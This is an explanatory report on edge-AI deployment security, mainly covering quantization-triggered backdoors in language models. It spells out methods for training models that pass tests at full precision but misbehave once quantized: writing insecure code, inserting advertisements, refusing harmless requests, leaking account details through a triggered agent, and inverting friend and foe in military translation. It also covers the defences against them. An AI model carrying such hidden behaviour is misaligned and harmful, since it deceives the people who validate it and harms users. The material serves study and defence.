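# Security of the path that takes AI models from cloud training to edge devices

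## How a trained model reaches an edge device, and who could interfere

Edge AI means running a machine-learning model on or near the device that collects the data, instead of sending the data to a distant server. The hardware that runs the model, called an edge device, can be a phone, a board with a dedicated accelerator chip, or a microcontroller, which is a single-chip computer that sells for a few dollars and often has less than a megabyte of memory. Phones that listen for "OK Google" and doorbell cameras that detect people both run models locally. Local processing gives faster answers, keeps recordings off the network and works without a connection. It can also save power, because a small sensor's radio may use more energy to send a measurement than its processor would use to analyse it, according to derekmolloy.ie's *From TinyML to Tiny Language Models*.

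Training still takes place mostly in data centres. Before a model reaches an edge device, it has to be made smaller, converted to another format and passed between several parties. Each step alters the model or gives another party the chance to copy or alter it, so the results of tests run before a step may no longer apply after it.

Research on these risks is young and uneven. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences from 2019 to 2025. Six of the attack papers dealt with adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. None of the defence papers addressed them, but the search covered only work on mobile and edge devices, so it excluded general defences against adversarial inputs. Only two attack papers dealt with tampering with the model or the software around it.

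### From checkpoint to firmware

A small image classifier illustrates the steps. It comes from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite that Banbury, Reddi and colleagues assembled with more than 50 organisations (*MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*, 2021). The classifier takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and returns ten probabilities, one for each class in the public dataset CIFAR-10, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. According to *Efficient Deployment of CNN Models on Multiple In-Memory Computing Units* (2025), a network of this type has about 78,000 weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts.

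When training ends, the developer's cloud account contains a checkpoint, a file that stores those numbers in 32-bit floating point. This is the source model. At four bytes per number, it takes up about 312 kilobytes, which is a lot for a chip that must also store a program.

| Step | What exists afterwards | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Checkpoint, about 312 kB of weights | The developer, or a public repository |
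| Pruning (optional) | Checkpoint of the same size with many zeros | The developer |
| Export | Frozen computation graph with its weights | The developer |
| Quantization and conversion | Model file of 96 KB | The developer, plus the tool's operator if the tool is a cloud service |
| Compilation and packaging | Firmware image with model and runtime inside | The developer or a build service |
| Signing | Firmware image plus signature | The device maker |
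| Delivery | Copies on update servers and in transit | The update host and network operators |
| Loading and execution | A copy in the device's flash memory, intermediate results in RAM | Whoever has the device |
| Offloading (optional) | An image or intermediate results on a server | The server's operator |

Pruning removes weights, or larger parts of a network, that contribute little to accuracy. In its simplest form it sets individual weights to zero. This doesn't shrink the file until a standard compression program such as gzip is run on it, because a zero takes as much room as any other number. In a tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, the compressed file was about three times smaller, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.9%. A microcontroller usually reads weights straight from flash memory without unpacking them, so for the small classifier this kind of pruning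 would shorten the download but free no space on the chip. Removing whole filters or layers would also free space on the chip.

Quantization does most of the shrinking. It rounds each weight to the nearest of a small set of evenly spaced values and stores a short integer in its place. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* gives the rule for turning the integer back into an approximate weight:

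real value = (stored integer − zero point) × scale

The scale is the step between neighbouring values, and the zero point is the integer that stands for 0. For weights, the specification sets the zero point to 0 and limits the integers to the range −127 to 127.

With a step size of s = 0.1, a source weight of 0.34 lies 3.4 steps from zero, so it is rounded to the integer 3, and the device reads it back as 3 × 0.1 = 0.30. The file does not record the missing 0.04. Every other weight between 0.25 and 0.35 also becomes 3. That interval contains about 3.4 million distinct 32-bit floating-point numbers, all stored as the same byte. (Practical step sizes are smaller. A layer whose largest weight is 0.5 could use 0.5/127, or about 0.004.) Someone who knows the rounding rule can therefore change the source model considerably without changing the deployed model at all, and quantization-activated backdoors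 exploit this.

The activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output, are rounded in a similar way. Their values are often lopsided around zero, so the zero point moves. With s = 0.1 and a zero point of −128, the available integers cover real values from 0 to 25.5, and an activation of 3.0 becomes −98. The right range depends on the data, so the converter runs a sample of typical images through the network and records the values that occur. Whoever supplies this calibration sample therefore has some influence on the deployed model.

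Storing each of the classifier's 78,000 parameters in 8 bits instead of 32 shrinks them by three quarters, from 312 KB to 78 KB. Banbury and colleagues report that the finished file is 96 KB. It also holds the list of operations and the scales, as well as the biases, which the format keeps at 32 bits.

The loss of accuracy is hard to predict, and a single converter setting can determine whether a product works. According to Google's *model optimization* page, the image classifier MobileNet-v1 shrinks from 16.9 to 4.3 megabytes and its accuracy drops from 70.9% to 65.7%, or only to 70.0% if training already simulates the rounding. The character error rate of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech rises from 6% to 44% with 8-bit weights and activations, but stays below 7% if the activations use 16 bits instead.

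To convert a model, the developer first exports it, which fixes the computation graph (the list of operations and how they connect) and drops the parts that only training needs. A converter then rewrites the graph in a format for small devices. For TensorFlow models, this is usually the .tflite format of TensorFlow Lite, which Google has renamed LiteRT (*EdgeMark*, 2025). Conversion can fail when the target format doesn't support an operation the model uses. *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) reported that TensorFlow had more than 1,400 operations, while TensorFlow Lite supported about 130. Models from other frameworks are often converted through ONNX, a common exchange format. *Reusing Deep Learning Models* (Davis, Jajal and colleagues, 2024) reports that ONNX converters commonly fail by crashing or by producing a model that is not equivalent to the original. A developer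 who doesn't compare the two models' outputs may ship the faulty one.

The next step depends on how the device will execute the model. In this field, a compiler, such as TVM, OpenVINO or Glow, turns a model's computation graph into code optimized for particular hardware. A runtime is the program on the device that loads a model file and executes it. The classifier's reference version uses the TensorFlow Lite Micro runtime. Many microcontrollers have no file system, so developers following TensorFlow's *Build and convert models* guide turn the model file into a C byte array. An ordinary C compiler then builds that array, the runtime and the application into one firmware image.

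David and colleagues chose a runtime over generated code because they wanted to update models in the field. Generated code scatters the weights and layer sizes through the executable, so changing the model means replacing the whole executable. A runtime keeps the model in one contiguous block of memory that an update can overwrite. An attacker who can write to that block can change the model in the same way.

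The device maker signs the image so that a device with the matching key can detect changes, then delivers it by cable in the factory or later over a network. On the device, the application gives the runtime the model, a table of the operations that the firmware supports, and a fixed area of working memory. The runtime reads the operations and sizes from the model, plans where to put each intermediate result, and then runs the operations one at a time for every input image. The runtime's code is the same for every model, but the model's contents determine which parts of that code run and which memory they use, so a malformed model can do more than give wrong answers.

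Some products add a last step, in which the device sends part of the work back to a server. The device may send only its difficult cases, which derekmolloy.ie describes as the industry's usual pattern in 2026. In split inference, the device instead computes the first layers and sends the activations. The classifier's whole input image is 3,072 bytes. The layer sizes in *An Empirical Study of Low Precision Quantization for TinyML* (2022) imply that at 8 bits the first layer's output is 16,384 bytes, more than five times the image, and that the output shrinks to 64 bytes just before the final layer. Splitting early therefore uses more bandwidth than sending the image, and splitting late leaves almost no computation for the server. There is little reason to split a network this small, but large language models on phones and workstations often do not fit on one device.

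### Why the device end is harder to protect than a server

A parking sensor is more exposed than a server in a locked building because people can walk up to it, open it and attach wires to it. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* adds that an offline device cannot receive new policies or notice that its maker has revoked a model or a key, so it has to carry out its checks alone. An operator can patch a server the same day, but many embedded devices are difficult or impossible to update after sale, so a weakness that researchers find in year two of a ten-year product may never be fixed.

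Memory constrains the defences as well as the model. One of the boards on which David and colleagues measured their runtime has 1 megabyte of flash and 0.38 megabytes of RAM. The runtime fits because it needs no operating system and is very small. Its core takes 16 kilobytes on a common Arm processor, according to Google. But without an operating system or virtual memory, little may separate the runtime from the rest of the firmware, and a memory error in one can spread to the other. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) warns that attackers may intercept or alter model updates, and that small devices struggle to run the cryptography that would stop them. According to an earlier survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, is too heavy for such microcontrollers, but secure boot, which checks firmware at start-up, is feasible.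 Phones don't have this difficulty, so advice for one class of edge device does not apply to another.

Hardware variety is the least obvious difference. Chip makers write their own optimized versions of each operation, and Google's specification allows for results that don't match its reference bit for bit. It includes tests with tolerances but offers no hard guarantees. The same 96 KB file may therefore return slightly different probabilities on two boards, even if nobody has tampered with either.

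### Who could interfere, and with what

Four things are worth protecting: the model's behaviour, the secrecy of its design and weights, the privacy of its inputs, and availability, meaning that the device keeps working. Which of these an attacker can compromise depends mostly on where along the path the attacker has access.

Many developers download a source model instead of training one, and the model's publisher controls every weight in it. A publisher can compromise the model's behaviour by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. A backdoored classifier might label images correctly until a small yellow square appears in a corner, and then label the image "truck". Davis and colleagues also describe attackers who imitate the name of a popular model in a public repository, and others who hide malware inside the weights. A publisher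 can also threaten availability with a file that crashes the runtime. The privacy of inputs is at less risk, because a classifier that turns pixels into ten numbers cannot send the pixels anywhere. However, inputs could be exposed if loading the file lets an attacker run code.

When a conversion tool runs as a service, as is common, its operator can see the full source model. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (2022) lists ten closed-source tool suites and nine open ones, and *Efficient Neural Networks for Tiny Machine Learning* (2023) describes one of the ten, Edge Impulse, as a cloud service. Testing can also involve handing over the model. *Elevating AI on the Edge* (Zimmermann, Groh and Kist, 2026) presents a platform to which users upload a model to measure its speed and power use on real microcontrollers. None of these sources reports misuse by an operator, but an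 operator could leak the model, view any customer images in the calibration sample, or change how the model behaves. The developer cannot find a malicious change by comparing the file before and after conversion, because conversion changes practically every byte. If the service closes, the developer may be unable to build an update.

Someone on the delivery path, such as the host of an update server or a person who controls the network, can copy the model from an unencrypted update. If the device does not check signatures, they can also replace the update and change the model's behaviour. They can keep a known flaw in place by blocking an update or resending an old version. On a phone, the model may be a separate file within an app. DeepPayload, a 2021 tampering attack listed by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, worked on 54 of 116 apps. Tampering can do more harm on a microcontroller, where the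 model and program travel in one image, because whoever can replace that image also controls the camera and the privacy of its inputs.

The holder of the device may be its owner, a thief or a technician who has it for an hour. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, showed that temporary access is enough to attack the MLPerf Tiny classifier. They programmed a second microcontroller to imitate the camera, fed 50,000 images to the target and read the predicted labels from its output pins, without seeing the weights. They used these images and labels to train a substitute network, which agreed with the target on 82 to 84% of inputs in their tests. They then altered 1,000 test images to mislead the substitute, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. When they gave the altered images to the original classifier, its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0%.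 The best rival attack that relies on the model's confidence scores lowered its accuracy by 19.7 percentage points. Some older attacks that use only the predicted label also succeed often, but they need thousands of queries for each image they alter.

The camera they imitated delivers at most 30 frames a second, so querying the classifier with 50,000 images takes at least 28 minutes, and the attacker does it once. The result is limited because those images came from the classifier's own training set, which an outsider would have to approximate, and because the changes were digital and specific to each image. Huckelberry and colleagues propose that an attacker could then print a sticker that hides a car from every parking sensor of one model, but this experiment did not test that. Even so, it suggests that a person who cannot open the firmware could still compromise the model's secrecy and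 its behaviour. The holder can also switch the device off or wear down its battery and, if the device watches other people, invade their privacy.

The operator of an offload server receives inputs or activations by design, so the main risk is to privacy. Sending activations instead of images protects privacy less than it seems to, because the input can be reconstructed from activations. The operator also controls what answer the device gets back, and whether it gets one. If a different company owns the part of the model that runs on the server, that company also relies on the operator to keep it secret.

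### Three questions to ask of any deployed model

A signature can show that a firmware image is the intended file, provided that the signing key is secure and the device checks the signature. It cannot show that the file is good. If a developer downloads a backdoored classifier and signs it, the signature will still be valid. Davis and colleagues note that a signature on a model confirms only its source, and that no known method confirms with high confidence that the model was trained on the data its maker names.

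Converters, compilers and runtimes all affect how a model runs, and a fault in any of them can make the correct file behave wrongly. Microsoft's guidance asks for attestation (signed evidence from a device about the hardware and software it is running) and provenance (a verifiable record of which inputs, tools and settings produced a file) for both the runtime and the components it loads. This evidence identifies the software but doesn't show that it works correctly, so an approved runtime with a bug in its file parser will still pass. Finding the bug requires testing the runtime against a written specification, with malformed files as well as good ones. Converters, compilers and runtimes that have been through such testing are called validated middleware.

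*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that similar accuracy before and after compression does not imply similar security, and that developers should repeat security tests after every transformation. The standard test for the small classifier uses 200 images. The reference version gets 86.5% of them right (173 images), and the benchmark sets the pass mark at 85% (170 images) to allow for differences in rounding between platforms. That margin is sensible for comparing chips, but it also lets a converted model pass with three more errors than the reference version. A backdoored classifier would score the full 173 as long as none of the 200 images contained the yellow square.

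## Quantization as a trigger for hidden behaviour: the GGUF attack

A tester who thought to try a yellow square would find that backdoor in the source model. A quantization-activated backdoor is harder to catch, because the source model can pass even a test for the exact behaviour the attacker planted. The misbehaviour appears only after someone rounds the weights to fit the model onto a smaller device. That person usually has no part in the attack and uses an unmodified tool.

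These attacks exploit a weakness that Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, call the validation-deployment gap. An organisation tests the source model, quantizes it, and deploys the result without repeating the tests. The paper does not claim that every organisation does this. Quantization can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, but in the attacks described here the attacker designs the change.

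### How one model hides inside another

With the step size of s = 0.1 used earlier, the interval for the stored integer 3 runs from 0.25 to 0.35. A language model can have billions of weights, each with such an interval, and any combination of values inside those intervals produces the same deployed model. The attacker looks for a combination that makes the full-precision model behave well even though the deployed model behaves badly.

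Small changes to individual weights can add up and change a model's output. Suppose a neuron adds up four weights and switches on if the total exceeds 1.1. If each source weight is 0.26, the total is 1.04 and the neuron stays off. After quantization, the device reads each weight back as 0.30. The total rises to 1.20 and the neuron switches on, although each weight has changed by only 0.04.

Dardini and colleagues prove that source models with different outputs can quantize to the same deployed model. If a weight affects the source model's output and its interval has some width, moving the weight from one end of the interval to the other changes that output but leaves the deployed model the same. The proof does not show that an attacker can make the difference large or useful. Doing that takes three stages of training.

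In the first stage, the attacker trains an ordinary model on bad examples, such as code with security holes, until it misbehaves both before and after quantization.

In stage two, the attacker quantizes this model and works out how far each source weight could move without changing the stored integer. If the stored values are evenly spaced, the limits lie half a step on either side of the value that the device reads back:

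lower limit = read-back value − s/2

upper limit = read-back value + s/2

A weight that stage one left at 0.34 has a read-back value of 0.30, so its limits are 0.25 and 0.35.

In stage three, the attacker retrains the model on clean examples. Training normally nudges each weight w in whichever direction reduces the model's errors. Here the attacker clips every weight to its interval after each nudge:

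new weight = clip(w − η × g, lower limit, upper limit)

The gradient g measures how quickly the errors grow as the weight grows, and the learning rate η scales each update. If an update takes the weight from 0.34 to 0.31, clipping doesn't change it. If a later update would take it to 0.22, clipping stops it at 0.25 (or slightly above, since a weight exactly on the boundary may round down to 2). By the end, the source model has unlearned the bad behaviour, but its weights still round to the integers from stage one, so quantizing it recreates the misbehaving model.

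This only works if the step size stays fixed. In simple formats, the step depends on the largest weight in a group. If retraining raised that weight from 0.5 to 0.6, every step would grow by a fifth and all the limits would shift. The attacker therefore freezes the largest weights. An attacker who doesn't know which format the victim will use can compute the limits for several formats and keep each weight within the range they all allow. If one format allows 0.25 to 0.35 and another allows 0.28 to 0.40, the weight must stay between 0.28 and 0.35.

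### From image classifiers to GGUF

The earliest of these attacks, from 2021, targeted image classifiers. In the typical method, described by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, the attacker trains the model to do three things at once: label clean images correctly, label images with a trigger patch correctly at full precision, and give those patched images the attacker's label after quantization. In 2024, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues extended the idea to language models without using a trigger patch, so that quantization alone changed the model's behaviour on ordinary requests.

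That 2024 attack covered only simple formats, whose rounding rule an attacker can work out exactly. Many people who run language models on their own hardware use a more complicated format, GGUF, which is the file format of the popular programs llama.cpp and ollama. Its most common compression methods, the k-quants, store each weight in roughly 2 to 6 bits. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the repository Hugging Face held more than 70,000 k-quant models, and that users had downloaded such models more than 100 million times.

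A k-quant fits its scales to the model. It divides the weights into superblocks of 256 and each superblock into sub-blocks of 16 or 32. For each sub-block, it looks for the scale and offset that minimize this sum over all the weights:

importance × (weight − (integer × scale + offset))²

The importance term gives some weights more influence than others, for example according to their size. The algorithm starts from a simple guess, then repeatedly changes the scale slightly, rounds the weights, and calculates the best scale and offset for the resulting integers. It then rounds the scales and offsets, using values shared by the whole superblock.

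This seemed to block the attack, because every weight in a sub-block influences the scale. If clean retraining moves one weight from 0.34 to 0.31, the best scale for its sub-block may change slightly, and a neighbouring weight near the edge of its interval may then round to a different integer. The attacker therefore cannot compute exact limits for any single weight, and freezing every weight that affects a scale would leave nothing to retrain.

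Egashira and colleagues worked around this by using limits that are probably right. They let each weight move only between its current value and its read-back value, a range they call an error-based interval. The weight of 0.34 may therefore move only between 0.30 and 0.34, rather than across the full range from 0.25 to 0.35. Every permitted move reduces the rounding error, so the algorithm will usually arrive at the same integers. They also freeze the sub-blocks that determine a superblock's shared values, as well as the largest and smallest weight in every other sub-block, which leaves about 75 to 82% of the weights free to move.

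The freezing was essential to the attack. In one test, the attackers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, mention McDonald's in its answers after 4-bit quantization. The quantized model did so in 4.7% of answers without freezing and in 78.1% with it.

Error-based intervals give the attacker less room than exact ones. They were three to four times narrower on two simple formats for which both kinds can be computed, but still wide enough for the clean-up to work. With the 4-bit format NF4, the source model Qwen2.5-3B wrote secure code 77.8% of the time after clean-up with error-based intervals, compared with 82.6% with exact intervals and 69.3% for the original model.

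Attacking several k-quant types at once can leave a weight with no room to move. If one type reads the weight of 0.34 back as 0.30 and another reads it back as 0.36, the first allows it only to fall and the second only to rise. Egashira and colleagues therefore widened the narrower intervals, reasoning that a weight already close to its read-back value probably has some room on both sides.

### What the GGUF attack achieved

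Egashira and colleagues tested three language models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B), nine k-quant types and three kinds of misbehaviour. They used the CodeQL scanner to check the code for vulnerabilities and another language model to judge the refusals. The table shows the results for a single version of Llama-3.1-8B that carried the attack for all nine types.

| Measure | Original model | Attacked source model | Attacked model after quantization (range over nine types) | Largest gap between source and quantized |
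|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 100.0% | 11.3% to 44.4% | 88.7 points |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9% to 85.9% | 85.0 points |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1% to 31.7% | 30.1 points |

The three gaps are the attacker's best results, each with a different k-quant type. The 88.7-point gap is partly due to clean retraining, which made the source model's code safer than the original's. The worst quantized version scored 60.2 points below the original model, which is still a severe drop. The improvement at full precision also helps the attacker, because a model that scores well on security tests attracts downloads. The source model kept nearly all of its general knowledge, scoring 65.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in the code experiment, against 65.9% for the original.

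The same pattern appeared when the attack planted compliance with harmful requests. The original Llama-3.2-1B complied with 20.0% of them. The attacked version complied with 4.3% at full precision, which made it look safer than the original, but with 92.0% after 4-bit quantization.

The attack only partly works on other fitted formats. With GPTQ, which uses sample data to reduce rounding error, Qwen2.5-1.5B's share of secure code fell from 96.0% to 42.6%, but the planted advertisement appeared in only 1.1% of answers.

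K-quants take some computing power to produce, so volunteers often make them and upload them for others. The volunteer may see only good behaviour from the source model, and the final user may never have the source model.

### Stronger and more specialised attacks in 2026

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, kept the three stages and changed what the model learns from. The 2024 attack trained on bad answers in stage one and on good answers in stage three. Contrastive training uses both at once and pushes them apart. In stage one it minimizes

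max(0, 0.9 × L_bad − 0.9 × L_good + 20) + 0.01 × L_bad²

L_bad and L_good are the model's losses on the bad and good answers. A low loss means the model gives that answer a high probability. The first term trains the model to make the bad answer much more likely than the good one, and drops to zero once it is. The second term keeps the probability of the bad answer high, regardless of the good answer. In stage three, the two answers swap roles in the loss and the clipping begins.

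On Llama-3.2-3B, the 2024 method planted an advertisement in 23 to 25% of the quantized model's answers, depending on the format. Contrastive training raised this to between 69 and 76%. For a model with a billion parameters, the two training phases took just over seven minutes in total on eight data-centre graphics processors. Song and colleagues tested only simple formats and left GGUF as an open question.

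*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) describes a 2026 attack by Zhan and colleagues that inserts unusually large weights to force other weights to round to zero, rather than relying on clipping. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.5, adding a single weight of 50 would increase the 8-bit step from about 0.004 to about 0.39, and every weight smaller than about 0.2 would then become zero. Across eight configurations in which the attack succeeded, Seo and colleagues found that the planted behaviour never appeared in the source models but appeared in 68% of tests after quantization.

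Other work targets agents, which are language models that call software tools. A bad output from an agent can become a payment or a deleted file before anyone reads it. Liu and Yan (2026), in *AGENTQ*, found that the 2024 method worked poorly on agents. The quantized agent made about five tool calls where one was expected, which a user would soon have noticed. They fixed this by planting the behaviour only in roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers and leaving unchanged the layers that matter most for formatting tool calls.

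None of the six attacked models misbehaved at full precision. After quantization, the attack succeeded in 76 to 100% of cases, but each of these figures comes from whichever of three formats worked best for the attacker, so the typical risk is lower. The attack needs a trigger in the input as well as quantization, and that trigger can arrive in a document the agent reads. In a simulated banking task, the quantized agent copied private account details into an outgoing payment in all 20 trials for each detail, while the full-precision agent never did. The attack failed completely under GPTQ, where the rounding of each weight depends on its neighbours.

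An attacker may not need to supply the model. Many users specialise a model with an adapter, a small file of weight changes added to an existing base model. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, showed that an adapter can carry the attack even when the base model has not been tampered with. The attacker cannot choose the base model's weights, so the interval method does not apply. The attack uses the rounding errors as its signal instead.

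To build such an adapter, the attacker quantizes the public base model with five common methods and records the errors each introduces. The attacker then trains the adapter on the base model both with and without these errors. For a chosen class of inputs, the adapter must give the correct answer without the errors and the attacker's answer with them. For all other inputs, it must give the correct answer in both cases. The attacker also varies the recorded errors slightly during training, so that the adapter doesn't depend on one exact setting of the victim's quantization tool.

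One of the adapters was a content filter. On the full-precision base, it wrongly passed 7.3% of requests in a prohibited category, the same share as the benign adapter it imitated. On quantized bases, it passed between 48 and 94%. Across three tasks, the attack succeeded in 40 to 78% of cases with 4-bit quantization methods that were not used in the training, including one GGUF format. With an 8-bit method, which has smaller rounding errors, it succeeded in only 12 to 16%.

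### Turning friend into foe in a translation model

Dardini and colleagues applied the three-stage attack to models that translate military radio messages from English into Ukrainian. In their setting, soldiers have handheld devices and no reliable connection, so local, compressed models make sense. They used two Meta models, NLLB-200 and M2M100, with 1.2 to 1.3 billion parameters each.

For stage one, the researchers prepared 2,000 message pairs in which the Ukrainian text swapped friend and enemy. For example, an English message confirming an enemy at a grid reference became a Ukrainian message confirming an ally there. Stage three used 5,000 correct pairs. The researchers then translated 1,000 new messages and counted how many friend-or-foe terms were inverted.

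| Model | Source model, 16-bit | 8-bit (LLM.int8()) | 4-bit (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 0.00% | 55.96% | 82.27% |
| M2M100 | 0.00% | 83.32% | 85.02% |

Ordinary quality checks would not reliably detect this damage. BLEU, a common translation score, measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. In the case with the highest inversion rate, M2M100's BLEU score fell by only about two points at 4 bits, from 33.42 to 31.30. It fell by five to six points in the other three cases, which a strict acceptance test might catch, but the tester could not tell from the lower score that the model had confused allies with enemies.

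In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on right-leaning political text in stage one and left-leaning text in stage three. A separate classifier then scored the models' summaries from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Quantization shifted the scores to the right by 0.22 to 0.33. This result is harder to interpret because some of the shift may reflect a source model that the stage-three training had pushed to the left. They did not establish that either source model was neutral.

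An outsider who publishes a poisoned model has to guess how other people will quantize it. Dardini and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong guess by building attacks for 8-bit quantization and then using three 4-bit formats instead. NLLB-200's inversion rate fell from 83.99% to 46.33% under NF4 and to 5.12% under the other two formats. M2M100's rate fell from 86.44% to about 6% under all three. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will survive. Survival also depends on the model and on where the format places its rounding boundaries.

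Switching formats gives a defender only limited protection. When the researchers excluded NLLB-200's word representations and output layer from the clean-up stage, the attack's success under NF4 rose from 46.33% to 71.75%. An attacker can also train for several formats from the start, as Song and colleagues did.

These figures show that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how it would perform in the field. A language model wrote all the English messages from templates with a limited military vocabulary, and NLLB-200, one of the two models under attack, supplied the correct translations. Such repetitive text probably makes the swap easier to learn than real radio traffic would. Each experiment ran only once, so the size of random variation is unknown. The paper also gives two rates for NLLB-200 at 8 bits, 55.96% in the main results and 83.99% in the transfer test, and doesn't explain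 the difference.

### When the quantization tool is the attacker

All these attacks use a malicious model or adapter with a legitimate tool. QURA, an attack by Chen and colleagues, instead starts with a clean source model and hides malicious code in the part of a quantization tool that rounds the weights. That code could come from an online conversion service, a rogue employee or a fake software package with a familiar name.

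At a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 falls between the integers 3 and 4. An ordinary quantization tool usually rounds it to 3, but QURA may round it to 4, which the device converts back to 0.40. Rounding one weight differently has little effect, but a network has millions of weights that can be rounded either way.

The malicious code first generates a small image patch that already pushes the model slightly towards the attacker's chosen label. It then works through the network layer by layer, calculating for each weight which rounding direction favours that label on patched images and which favours accuracy on clean ones. It uses the shared direction when the two agree. When they conflict, it favours the backdoor for a small share of the weights, picking those that help the backdoor most and harm accuracy least. It then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the lost accuracy. The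 only data it needs is the calibration sample that users supply anyway, which in these experiments was 512 images for the smaller datasets.

When quantized to 4 bits, the image classifier VGG-16 gave the attacker's label to every patched image in a test with 100 classes. Its accuracy on clean images was only 0.86 percentage points lower than after ordinary quantization. At 8 bits, a rounding choice changes each weight much less, and the attack's success rate fell to 83.61%. The attack was less successful in most tests against ResNet-18, another common classifier.

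Testing the source model does not detect this attack, because the source model is clean. Comparing it with the deployed model on ordinary images also reveals little, because those images don't contain the patch. A defender cannot reliably detect the attack by looking for weights that weren't rounded to the nearest value, since legitimate methods also depart from nearest rounding to preserve accuracy. The best protection is a trustworthy quantizer, but it does not protect against a poisoned GGUF source model. Attackers can also exploit the compiler.

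### How well the defences work

Defences against poisoned source models mostly try to disrupt the attacker's arrangement of weights. The simplest is to add a little random noise before quantizing, so that some weights cross into a neighbouring interval. Egashira and colleagues found that this worked against their GGUF attack. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 was enough to restore Llama-3.1-8B's code security, but Qwen2.5-3B needed ten times as much, a level that began to degrade Llama. Defenders therefore have to find the right level for each model by experiment, which is difficult if they don't know what misbehaviour to test for.

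Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, replace random noise with a calculated push. Their method, QVec, measures how far quantization moves each weight and then shifts the source weight in the opposite direction before quantizing again:

corrected weight = w − α × (read-back value − w)

The strength α is the same for every weight. Quantization lowers the weight of 0.34 by 0.04, so with α = 0.3, QVec raises it by 0.012 to 0.352, and it now rounds to 4. A weight of 0.31 rises only to 0.313 and still rounds to 3. If the step size stays fixed, QVec changes the rounded values only of weights that were close to the edge of their interval.

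On the language model Gemma-2B, QVec cut the rate of injected content from as much as 92.9% to 0.07%, the same as in the original model. It reduced unwanted refusals less, from 60.7% to 10.3% in one 4-bit format. The procedure chooses a value of α that keeps accuracy acceptable. Where examples of the attack are available, it picks the value that suppresses the attack best, but a real defender would rarely have such examples.

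ReQOR, the defence from Seo and colleagues, puts back some of what quantization removed. It runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts. At each layer, it gives the same input to the full-precision and quantized versions of that layer and records how their outputs differ. It then finds the main patterns in these differences and adds a small correction to the layer that restores the full-precision result along those patterns. It needs no examples of the attack, but it needs the full-precision source model and assumes that model behaves well.

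Seo and colleagues compared several defences, including QuantGuard, which uses training to choose a new rounding direction for each weight. The first results column shows how often Qwen2.5-3B's answers contained an advertisement after a contrastive attack. The second shows the success rate of the outlier attack across eight configurations.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Contrastive attack | Outlier attack | Change in MMLU on Qwen2.5-3B |
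|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 76.44% | 68.17% | 0 |
| Random noise (0.001) | Source model and a suitable noise level | 0.00% | 58.67% | −0.51 points |
| QVec (α = 0.3) | Source model and a suitable strength | 0.00% | 65.58% | −5.55 points |
| QuantGuard | Source model, 1,000 harmless samples and further training | 0.00% | 69.42% | +0.44 points |
| ReQOR, small version | Source model and 50 harmless prompts | 0.00% | 6.92% | +1.74 points |
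| ReQOR, full version | Source model and 50 harmless prompts | 0.00% | 0.33% | +2.97 points |

Every defence in the table stopped the contrastive attack in this test, but only ReQOR worked against the outliers. Shifting a weight slightly or rounding it the other way has little effect when one very large neighbouring weight has stretched the whole scale. Even with ReQOR, unwanted refusals on a smaller Qwen model remained at about 11%. The full version of ReQOR also loses much of the memory saved by quantization, raising the average model size from 2.81 to 4.90 gibibytes. The small version needs only 2.90, which makes it the more realistic choice for an edge device. Neither version helps someone who has downloaded only a finished GGUF file, because that person has no source model to compare it with.

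A defender can also leave the weights alone and compare behaviour. Li and colleagues tested the full-precision and quantized versions on the same labelled questions and counted the answers that were right before quantization and wrong afterwards. They grouped the questions by correct answer, with 60 in each group, and rejected the adapter if these errors exceeded a set limit in any group. This caught their own malicious adapters in 99 to 100% of trials and wrongly rejected honest ones in at most 4%.

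The result is encouraging, but those adapters misbehaved on a whole class of ordinary inputs, such as financial news with a negative tone, so a well-chosen set of questions was bound to include some. An agent triggered only by a particular phrase could pass the same test. Liu and Yan therefore recommend combining the comparison with a search for triggers. They also found inspecting the weights of little use, because the statistics of their attacked models matched those of clean ones to three or four significant figures.

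The main gap in this evidence is the lack of tests against attackers who adapt to the defence. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attack designed to keep its differences small on the harmless prompts that ReQOR uses to detect them. The main experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues also do not include an attacker who knows the defence. Chen and colleagues, however, report that the QURA attack can be adapted to get past existing defences. The success rates in the table therefore describe attacks that did not try to evade the defence.

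### Whether anyone has used such an attack

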